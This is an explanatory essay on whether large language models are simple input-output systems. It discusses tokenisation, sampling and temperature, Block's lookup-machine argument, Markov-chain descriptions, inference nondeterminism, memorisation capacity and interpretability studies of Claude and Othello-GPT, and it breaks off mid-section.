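# Are language models simple input-output systems?

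## What is meant by calling a language model an input-output system

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Critics often call them mere input-output systems, meaning that text goes in, text comes out, and nothing worth mentioning happens in between. Engineers use the same phrase as a neutral technical description. The phrase covers at least three different claims, so both groups can accept it and still disagree about how the models work.

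A user might ask a language model to find a quiet hotel near the conference. A model given only this request and no tools can ask which conference, or name hotels that occurred in its training text, but it cannot check that those hotels still exist. If ordinary software also gives the model the conference programme and forty guest reviews, it can draw a conclusion that no reviewer stated, for example that a hotel beside a tram depot is a bad choice for a light sleeper. With a search tool, the model can write a query for the venue's address, read the result, write another query for hotels within walking distance, and drop a candidate when a review mentions the nightclub downstairs. "Input-output" seems a fair description of the first reply but an odd one for the series of searches, although the network may be identical in all three cases and performs the same kind of calculation each time.

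### Tokens, weights and context

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4's software cuts into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine how it turns input into output. The largest version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, has 70 billion of them. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces the next token, including instructions, conversation, added documents and its own earlier output. A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the context and produces a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a token and appends it to the context, and the network runs again.

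Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Later training adjusts the same weights using examples of instructions and good responses, and people's judgements about which answers they prefer. Developers then normally freeze the weights, so an ordinary conversation doesn't change them.

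### The model and the system around it

A chat assistant consists of more than a network. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) argues that much of the confused talk about these products comes from failing to make four distinctions.

The pretraining objective is distinct from the deployed system. The model is the trained network, and the system is the whole product, including its instructions, memory, search and tools. It also includes the harness, which is the ordinary software that builds the context, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Someone who argues that a product is "just next-token prediction" describes how developers pretrained the network, then draws a conclusion about everything built on top of it. Two medical trials that Lin cites show how much what surrounds the model can matter. In a randomized trial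 from 2024, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than that control group. A follow-up trial kept the same cases and scoring rubric but changed the procedure. The clinician and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis. Clinicians' accuracy was 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

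Lin also distinguishes between the distribution a model has learned and a single sample from it. The network outputs a set of probabilities, and the text on the screen is one sample from them, drawn under settings that the product's makers chose. Two people who send the hotel request can get different hotels. A single answer, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do.

The distinction about memory matters most for the phrase "input-output". Lin divides memory into what the weights encode, what the current context contains, and what the product stores elsewhere, in logs, profiles or databases, and puts back into the context when needed. For the same product, "the model remembers me" can be true of the stored notes while "the model remembers nothing" is true of the weights.

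Finally, Lin distinguishes competence at tasks from agency, by which he means beliefs, desires and intentions. He thinks current models have considerable functional understanding in bounded domains but lack unified beliefs and human-like understanding. The distinction is useful even to readers who disagree with either claim, because we can test whether a system searches for a hotel, and how well, without settling whether it wants to find one.

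### Three readings of the phrase

The *formal reading* is the very undemanding claim that each output depends only on the input, the weights and chance. It would be false of a model if, for example, a user told the model a secret on Monday and it reliably revealed the secret in a fresh conversation on Tuesday, with the same weights and no trace of the secret in the context. A product with a memory feature can appear to do this, but it saves a note on Monday and places it in Tuesday's context, so the formal reading still holds as long as the note counts as part of the input.

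The *stored-pattern reading* is the claim that a system gets from input to output by recalling text or following surface associations, with no intermediate computation about the subject matter. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program from the 1960s, worked purely in this way. It searched the user's sentence for ranked key words, and anyone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" would get one of its stock replies about fathers. The program computed nothing about families. For language models, the philosopher Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the corresponding hypothesis as memorisation plus "stochastic table look-up", and contrasts it with the hypothesis that the network builds internal stand-ins for features of its subject and works with those.

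According to Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions. First, the state must carry information about the feature, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Formally, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z) must be greater than zero, where R is the state, z is the feature, and H is the average surprise at learning a value. Second, the system must be able to use that information. Third, that use must enable behaviour that still works when circumstances change slightly. Fourth, the state must help cause the behaviour. This excludes incidental information, such as the information a map of Toronto carries about its ink, which plays no part in navigation. These conditions indicate what evidence would count against the stored-pattern reading. If researchers found a state that stood for the city of the conference, changed it to stand for another city, and saw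 the recommended hotels change accordingly, recall of text alone would be a poor explanation.

On the *passive reading*, the system works only with the information it is given and does not seek what it lacks. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define information gathering as acting in order to modify future percepts, where a percept is whatever an agent takes in at a given moment. Their example is looking both ways before crossing a road. A hotel system that searched for the venue's address because it lacked one would count against the passive reading.

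A search alone would not be quite enough evidence, though, because the harness may run one for every message by a fixed rule, without the model choosing anything. Even a check that an agent starts itself can be part of a fixed routine. Russell and Norvig describe the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes inside to check that all is well, and then comes out to drag the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step and continues the same plan, even after dozens of such interventions. Better evidence is a search that happens when, and only when, information is missing, and that changes what the system does next.

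A system can fit almost any combination of the three readings. For example, a system that reasons elaborately about its documents may never look for another one, and a list of canned responses could include a search query.

### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave an argument implying that talking to a model cannot, in general, settle whether the stored-pattern reading is true of it. Block imagines listing every string of sentences that people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite set. A large team of programmers keeps only the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and records them on tape. When an interrogator types sentence A, a machine searches the tape for strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second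 sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine searches for strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on for the hour.

Such a machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes this in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. Whoever is right about intelligence, two machines that give the same replies may arrive at them in different ways, and an observer can't tell the machines apart by their replies.

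A real language model can't literally be a machine of this kind, because there are too many possible exchanges to list. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different 100-token exchanges. Most of those are gibberish, but a list of only the sensible ones would still be too long to store. Block considers an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences, supposes (arbitrarily, as he admits) that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, and gets 10^1500 strings. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates 10^400 entries for 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The observable universe contains fewer than 10^80 atoms. Llama 2, with its 70 billion weights, was trained on about 2 trillion (2 × 10^12) tokens of text, so almost none of the possible exchanges could have appeared in its training data.

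Block anticipated the objection and replied that his machine need only be logically possible. That is a good reply if the subject is the concept of intelligence, but it does not help explain what is running in a data centre. Block also mentions a more modest design, a hybrid that combines a relatively small number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's. The counting argument does not apply to this design, which is also closer to what present-day sceptics have in mind. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the deflationary view as treating models as real-world approximations of Block's machine, which run on counts of word sequences or on a broad collection of shallow heuristics. It argues that findings from inside the networks make this view increasingly hard to defend. Rejecting the view need not mean accepting that the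 models have minds. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, contrasts the models' proficient use of language with a search through prerecorded strings, but still denies that they have communicative intentions.

Millière and Buckner propose taking as a null hypothesis that a language model is a lookup machine, until evidence refutes it. Behaviour can supply some of that evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Deep networks can memorise randomly assigned labels for millions of examples, so a correct answer proves little if the question and its answer were in the training data, and GPT-4's developers have not published its training data. Wrong answers are ambiguous too. Yetman points out that a person who holds a good map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, even though it is still a map. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)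 notes that human-like performance in models is often brittle, and that methods for examining a network's interior can now show what information it encodes and how it uses that information. Those methods give more direct evidence about whether a model is only looking up stored patterns.

### What "simple" could mean

Block's machine relies on the difference between what Russell and Norvig call an *agent function* and an *agent program*. The function maps everything an agent has perceived so far to an action, and the program is the concrete implementation that computes the function. One could in principle write out any agent's function as a table, whether the agent is a person or a thermostat, with a probability for each action if the agent sometimes acts at random. Calling something an input-output system in this formal sense means that it has an agent function, which settles little because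 every agent has one.

Very different programs can compute the same function. People once looked up square roots in large printed tables. A calculator computes the same function over the table's range with a five-line program for Newton's method, which starts with a guess and repeatedly improves it. Russell and Norvig calculate that a lookup table for chess would need at least 10^150 entries, and they describe the central task of artificial intelligence as getting good behaviour from a smallish program instead of a vast table.

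They then sort programs by what the choice of action depends on, which gives "simple" a usable meaning. A *simple reflex agent* responds only to the current percept, using rules of the form "if this, then do that". Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. This works well if the cleaner can sense which square it is on. Without that sensor, if its rule for a clean square is "move left" and it starts on the left square, it will try to move left for ever.

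An agent with internal state keeps track of what it cannot currently perceive. To tell whether the car ahead has just braked, for example, a driver must compare the current view with the previous one. A model-based agent updates its state using knowledge of how the world changes and what its own actions do. A goal-based agent also considers which actions would lead to a desired result, so giving it a new destination changes its behaviour without anyone rewriting its rules.

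Where a language model belongs in this scheme depends on where one draws its boundary. A forward pass responds only to the current context, and the weights retain nothing from one conversation to the next, so the network alone resembles a simple reflex agent. But the context includes the conversation so far and the model's own earlier text. The harness stores that text and supplies it again, so it serves as internal state for the larger system. One cannot infer from the label "reflex" whether the network also contains anything like a model of hotels, streets and noise. Similarly, if the user changes "quiet" to "cheap" and the system switches from checking reviews for noise to checking prices, it behaves as a goal-based agent would, but a large enough set of reflex rules could produce the same switch.

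## One pass through the network and the choice of the next token

A language model's reply begins with one forward pass, a long but fixed series of calculations. Suppose the context ends with "The hotel beside the tram depot is".

### From tokens to probabilities

The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training along with the other weights. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so in Millière and Buckner's illustration, "age" lies close to "epoch" and far from "coffee". The network also adds information about each token's position. The way the software splits text into tokens matters because the network doesn't receive the individual letters or digits. GPT-3 received "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41", and Millière and Buckner think such uneven splitting explains much of why models can struggle with arithmetic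 on longer numbers.

The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step, the network updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it. Several attention heads do this in parallel. Each head computes a score for every pair of tokens, which determines how much the earlier token contributes to the later token's new vector. For the word "it", for example, one head might give a high score to the noun that "it" refers to. A word like "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence, but after a few blocks its vector can reflect whether the text is about rivers or loans.

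The feed-forward step works on each vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another table. After the last block, the network uses the vector at the final position ("is" in this example) to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

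pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, τ is a setting called the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Suppose a vocabulary had only three tokens, "noisy", "cheap" and "closed", with scores of 5, 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the exponentials would be 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so "noisy" would get a probability of 148.4/158.5, or about 0.94.

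| Token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noisy | 5 | 0.997 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| cheap | 2 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| closed | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Only the differences between scores matter. If "noisy" scores 3 points higher than "cheap", it is about 20 times as probable at temperature 1 (e³), but only about 4.5 times as probable at temperature 2 (e^1.5). At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding.

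### The loop, and the Markov chain it forms

The software around the model keeps choosing tokens and rerunning the network until it draws a special token that means "stop", as *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes. A chatbot puts this loop inside a second one, which alternates the user's messages with the model's replies.

A network trained to predict ordinary text needs help to produce conversation. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan pointed out in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a question followed directly by its answer may not be a very likely sequence in such text, whereas a script with named speakers is. Developers could therefore place a short sample dialogue between a user and a knowledgeable assistant before the user's question. Later training now makes much of this prompting unnecessary.

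One can describe the whole loop as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, showed that any model with a finite vocabulary and a bounded context fits this definition if the state is the entire context. Each step appends a token, and once the context is full, the oldest token drops out.

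With T possible tokens and a context of up to K tokens, there are T + T² + … + T^K states, or roughly T^K. For two tokens and a context of up to three, that makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. Zekri and colleagues trained a small network of this size on a string of 40 zeros and ones, in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even, and wrote out all its probabilities in a 14 × 14 table. Each context can lead to only two others, so 28 of the 196 entries are non-zero. If the chain runs long enough, it settles into a distribution that no longer depends on the starting prompt. This took about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 steps at temperature 2, but at temperature 0.2 the chain had not settled after a million steps.

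The same table for GPT-3, with about 50,000 tokens and a context of 2,048, would have around 10^9628 rows. Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries at about 10^9632 and compare it with the 5 × 10^11 tokens of GPT-3's training text. Nearly every entry therefore comes from some rule that the network applies to contexts that were not in its training text. The Markov description doesn't specify that rule, because the proof works for any architecture that ends in a softmax, whatever its internal workings.

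An n-gram model, which is much cruder than a neural language model, estimates the next word from counts of which words followed the last few words in a body of text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that an n-gram model is also a Markov chain on contexts, with the same appending and dropping of tokens. The two kinds of model get their probabilities differently. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an n-gram model takes them from frequencies, while a neural network learns a function that can also supply them for sequences absent from the training data. A table of counts could also handle new sequences, for instance by using only the last two words when a longer match is missing, but it would do so badly.

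The word "Markov" also wrongly suggests that a language model in ordinary use remembers only the last word. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) makes that simplification but acknowledges that in practice the next token depends on a long run of earlier ones. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives something close to one-word memory for a transformer, the type of network described above, but only in the limit of very long contexts. It offers this result as an account of why models sometimes repeat themselves. The result does not apply when a model correctly quotes a detail from the first page of a long document.

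The Markov description yields one striking prediction, which concerns repetition. Under greedy decoding, each context has exactly one successor, and the number of contexts is finite. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that a model running forever without outside input must therefore return to an earlier context and repeat the same cycle from then on. The proof guarantees this only after an astronomical number of steps, so it cannot explain why some models start repeating themselves within a page.

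*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) gives the chance that a loop continues as the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Plain softmax sampling leaves every token some probability, so the model can always escape the loop. Software that keeps only the most probable tokens can make escape impossible by discarding every token that would break the loop.

The Markov chain only describes what a model does while it receives no outside input. When a user sends another message, or the harness inserts a search result, the next context depends on something that the model's own probabilities do not cover.

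### Different answers to the same prompt

Sampling is the usual reason one prompt gets different replies. In the example above, sampling at temperature 1 would pick a token other than "noisy" about once in sixteen draws. One different token changes the context for every later forward pass, so the rest of the reply can be entirely different. Greedy decoding should prevent this, yet commercial models still give varying replies at temperature 0.

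In September 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers keep only a limited number of digits for each number, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

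The order of additions changes because a server handles requests from many users in batches and splits up its sums differently for small and large batches. The rounding errors in one person's reply thus depend on how busy the service is, although no content passes from one request to another. Many engineers had blamed the graphics processors that run the models, since these perform many additions at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. He rejects this explanation because the usual software for a forward pass does not let the order of additions depend on which finish first. When he repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times, the results agreed to the last bit.

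To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at temperature 0 and with 1,000 tokens per reply. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common one occurred only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 of them placed the birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". (Tiny rounding errors can only tip the choice where two tokens have almost equal scores.)

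The lab then rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short replies on a smaller model. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, soon added the method to their software (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

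The formal reading still holds if the input includes every request in the batch, because the server's calculation is deterministic given all of them. A single user knows only their own request, so the rest of the batch is effectively random to them.

### From "it computes a function" to "it is only that"

One can describe everything up to this point without mentioning hotels, noise or sleep, which may suggest that a language model has nothing to do with such things. Shanahan gives a careful version of this argument. When someone prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was", he writes, they are really asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the statistics of a vast body of public text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. The network performs the same operation when it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", or a sentence about where Frodo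 Baggins returned with "the Shire", although the reader sees a historical fact, a line from a nursery rhyme and a fact about a novel. On this view, knowing that "Burundi" probably follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" does not amount to knowing where Burundi is.

Shanahan anticipated the objection that training might have produced internal mechanisms that deserve words like "knowledge". He answered that no such mechanism can in itself be sensitive to truth, because the bare network has nothing outside its words to check them against. This is a strong point about access to the world, but it does not settle whether the stored-pattern reading is right, because a network without that access could still compute a good deal about hotels from the text it has.

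Shanahan later clarified that he never meant to defend the reductive view. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he writes that he should have said many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it. He now stresses that systems differ in how close they come to the situations in which people ordinarily speak of belief. A simple chatbot cannot check whether a particular pot is full of water. A system that fetches web pages comes closer to those situations, and one that controls a robot comes closer still. His argument therefore applies mainly to the bare network, and it weakens as developers add ways for the system to find things out.

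Bertram Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, goes further and denies that the models reason. He starts from definitions of reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. He argues that a language model is an implicit Markov kernel, a rule that assigns each context a probability distribution over next tokens. The kernel is implicit because the weights generate the probabilities, which are not stored in a table. Training rewards matching the data and does not enforce logic, so he attributes any appearance of reasoning in the outputs to regularities in the data.

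Højer also proposes two measures of how far a model falls short. Rewording a problem without changing its logic should shift the model's probabilities by no more than a small amount ε. If y follows from x by a rule of logic, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ after x. A model does badly on the first measure if it judges a hotel unsuitable for a light sleeper when the reviewer's name is Anna, but suitable when it is Maria. Højer cites studies in which models fail in such ways, but he has not yet run the experiments he plans. He would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample. He accepts that models score better when they write out intermediate steps, and attributes this to the greater computational power that the extra text gives them.

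The part about training seems right, since nothing in the objective guarantees consistency. The Markov kernel contributes less to Højer's argument than it appears to, because a program that applied the rules of logic flawlessly to every context of bounded length would also be a Markov kernel, with ε and δ both at zero. The argument depends mainly on the failures, which have to be established by experiment, and the results can differ between models. Failures of this kind are also compatible with some ability to reason. Højer takes his standard of invariance from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that people often violate it.

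Millière and Buckner call the step from "it computes a function" to "it is only that" the redescription fallacy. A critic commits it by describing a system in low-level terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction, and concluding that it cannot have some higher-level capacity. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony, since it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think, since it is a collection of firing neurons. The conclusion also requires evidence that a system of that kind cannot carry out the process in question. However, the fallacy in the critic's argument is not evidence that a model has any particular capacity.

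Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that a low-level explanation debunks a higher-level one only if accepting the first means rejecting the second, and the first is the better explanation. They doubt that accepting "it just predicts the next token" usually means rejecting a higher-level explanation. Predicting what comes after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a logic problem.

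On the second condition, they object that such explanations fit any output and so predict nothing. A sceptic may reply that these explanations predict fragile performance, but that prediction comes from the more specific hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns. The description "next-token prediction" is equally compatible with pattern matching and with a general ability.

Specific low-level facts can still explain a great deal. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues attribute this to the model receiving something like "str", "aw" and "berry" instead of individual letters. They also grant that debunking may work in some cases. For example, training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains why a model can produce such descriptions, without supposing that it has experiences. They conclude that the debunking arguments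 do not rule out attributing undemanding mental states such as beliefs to a model, but that consciousness calls for much more caution.

An earlier paper, *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024), argues that a consistent sceptic should say a model only crunches numbers, rather than that it only predicts tokens. If the sceptic replies that developers optimised the number-crunching to predict tokens, the same reasoning should count the fact that they then optimised the token prediction for answering questions and giving advice. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber think language models are like Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds for children. WD-40, by contrast, remains a water displacer even though many people use it as a lubricant, because there is little sign that its makers ever adapted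 it for that.

This is a reasonable account of what the models are for, but it doesn't show how they work. A lookup machine would also be a question-answerer in this sense if engineers kept improving it until its users were satisfied. The paper's second example doesn't show how the models work either. It compares a model trained on baseball with one trained on baking. Only the first can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s, and "next-token prediction" doesn't explain the difference. But a sceptic can explain it by the different training texts, without supposing anything elaborate inside either network.

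Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, dispute the assumption that a simple objective must produce a simple system. Evolution selected for reproduction, they argue, so the same reasoning would make humans "just next-child producers". They concede that the environment humans evolved in may have been richer than online text. They also point out that developers now often train models to do more than predict the next token, since later stages reward helpful or correct answers, although pretraining still takes most of the data and computing power. After such training, a model's probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how public text would continue, so Shanahan's account of the question "really" put to the model is less accurate than it was for the earliest systems. The paper offers no positive argument that the models have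 cognition.

The blogger Scott Alexander develops the evolutionary comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He distinguishes the process that shaped a system from the procedures the system ended up with. Evolution shaped the brain, and according to the theory of predictive coding, the brain then organises itself by predicting its next sensory input. Yet someone doing a sum carries the one without thinking about reproduction or sensory input. Alexander argues that a model shaped by token prediction may likewise contain ordinary procedures for arithmetic. He admits that the parallel is inexact, and it depends partly on predictive coding, which is influential but not settled.

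He also gives an example that does not depend on brains. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break, which is a literal case of next-token prediction. They found that the network represents the relevant quantities as positions along curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating those curves. This method is much more complex than predicting line breaks from a count of which token usually precedes them.

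## Whether answers are looked up or computed inside the network

Predicting where a line of text breaks is a narrow skill, so a model could have an elaborate procedure for it and still produce most of its other answers from stored text. Working out how much text a network can store is one way to limit how many of its answers could be looked up.

### How much the weights can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) treats memorisation as compression. A model has memorised a text to the extent that someone who has the model can encode the text in fewer bits than someone who doesn't. An event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so the researchers could calculate the code length from the model's probabilities.

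A short code doesn't prove storage, because a model may give the right answer to a sum a high probability by adding. Morris and colleagues therefore subtracted whatever a reference model of the data's general regularities could already predict. They call the rest unintended memorisation:

mem = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

Here H(X | Θ) is the number of bits needed to encode the data X using only the reference model Θ, and H(X | Θ, Θ̂) is the number needed using both Θ and the trained model Θ̂.

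To find the upper limit on how much a network can memorise, researchers trained small networks on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, so a string takes 704 bits, and no rule can shorten it. If a string can be encoded in only 4 bits with the help of a trained network, the network has memorised the other 700. The networks had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. They memorised small sets of strings completely, but with larger sets, memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A network with 6.86 million weights stopped at 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Storing each weight in 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

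The paper mentions a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, this model could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is about 0.002 bits per training token. Even if each token contained only one bit that the general regularities of language couldn't predict, the training text would contain about 520 times as many of these bits as the weights could store. This calculation is rough because it applies a figure from small networks to one 400 times larger than the largest of them.

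Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per weight for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to its own small transformers in 96 training runs and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight. By these estimates, the training text exceeds the capacity by even more.

Still, 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 6,000 novels, and a network doesn't have to divide its storage evenly. It can reproduce a famous speech word for word while storing almost nothing specific about most of the web pages in its training text.

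Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real web text, after removing duplicates. Once the text exceeded a network's capacity, the network began to do better on text it had not seen. One theory they mention is that a network without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and so picks up general patterns. They also gave networks the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they continued it exactly. After training on a very small set, a network could do this for every passage. With large sets the success rate fell until it was nearly the same as for passages outside the training text. An exact continuation can therefore mean only that the passage was predictable. (Real training text contains many duplicates, which presumably makes actual storage more common than in this experiment.)

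So a language model can't be a stored copy of its training text. It could still be a large collection of shallow rules, which would take up much less room than the text. To test this, researchers have to look at what the network does between receiving a question and answering it.

### Reading and altering internal activity

A probe is a small separate model, often a linear formula, that researchers train to predict some fact from the vectors inside a network. If a probe can accurately predict whether reviews it was not trained on describe a noisy hotel, the vectors must contain that information. The network might not use it, though, so researchers also change the vectors, let the forward pass continue, and check whether the output changes as expected.

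The first well-known case was Othello-GPT, a small GPT-style network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network received only the names of squares, with no board or rules, yet nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. Which moves are legal depends on which discs earlier moves have flipped, so keeping track of the board would help with the predictions. Using probes, the researchers could recover the contents of each square from the network's vectors. When they altered the vectors as if a disc had changed colour, the predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no real game could produce, which looking up stored games can't explain.

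Li and colleagues needed non-linear probes to read the board state from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if they trained it to classify discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by whether they were black or white. A probe can thus fail because researchers chose the wrong categories for it, even if the information is there.

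For a chat model, nobody has a list of the right terms in advance. Single neurons help little, because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for its feed-forward steps, made up of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled each feature by reading passages in which it was active, such as passages about Texas. Then they drew graphs of how the features influenced one another to produce a particular output. Because the substitute only approximates the original network, they tested the graphs by suppressing or adding features in the original.

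### From Dallas to Austin

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude correctly continued with "Austin". The model could have recalled the whole answer from a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph contained the two-step route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin".

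Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed parts of this route. Without the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. The model produced words that weren't capitals when they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

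The network also seems to link Dallas to Austin directly, since the graph had connections from Dallas features to Austin features alongside the route through Texas. A stored pattern therefore explains part of this answer, but not all of it.

Another experiment suggests that the intermediate steps don't depend much on the words used. Researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the computation, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, taken from an English prompt, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. Associations between neighbouring English words would not carry over to Chinese in this way.

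The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers selected it from their successes. Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for the examples in the paper, they write, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas experiment shows that Claude can take an intermediate step, but not how often it does.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

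Although Claude produces one token at a time, it can identify possible rhymes for a line of verse before it starts writing the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

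They then added features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the next line ended with that word. One poem began with a silver moon that casts its gentle light. Claude's next line normally ended in "night", but with the "rabbit" features added, it ended with a lone white rabbit on a path. In the original couplet, the intervention had an effect only when made at the line break. The researchers found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or the right feature may not have been among their 30 million.

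Each forward pass still ends in one token, but attention gives later passes access to the vectors computed at the line break, including any information they contain about the planned rhyme. This is consistent with the formal reading, because those vectors depend only on the weights and the context. The experiment contradicts the idea that a network trained to predict the next token cannot prepare for later ones.

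### Unspoken steps that a model can report

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more systematic test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal vectors that tend to make a model produce a particular word, now or later. That tendency varies with the context, so they averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

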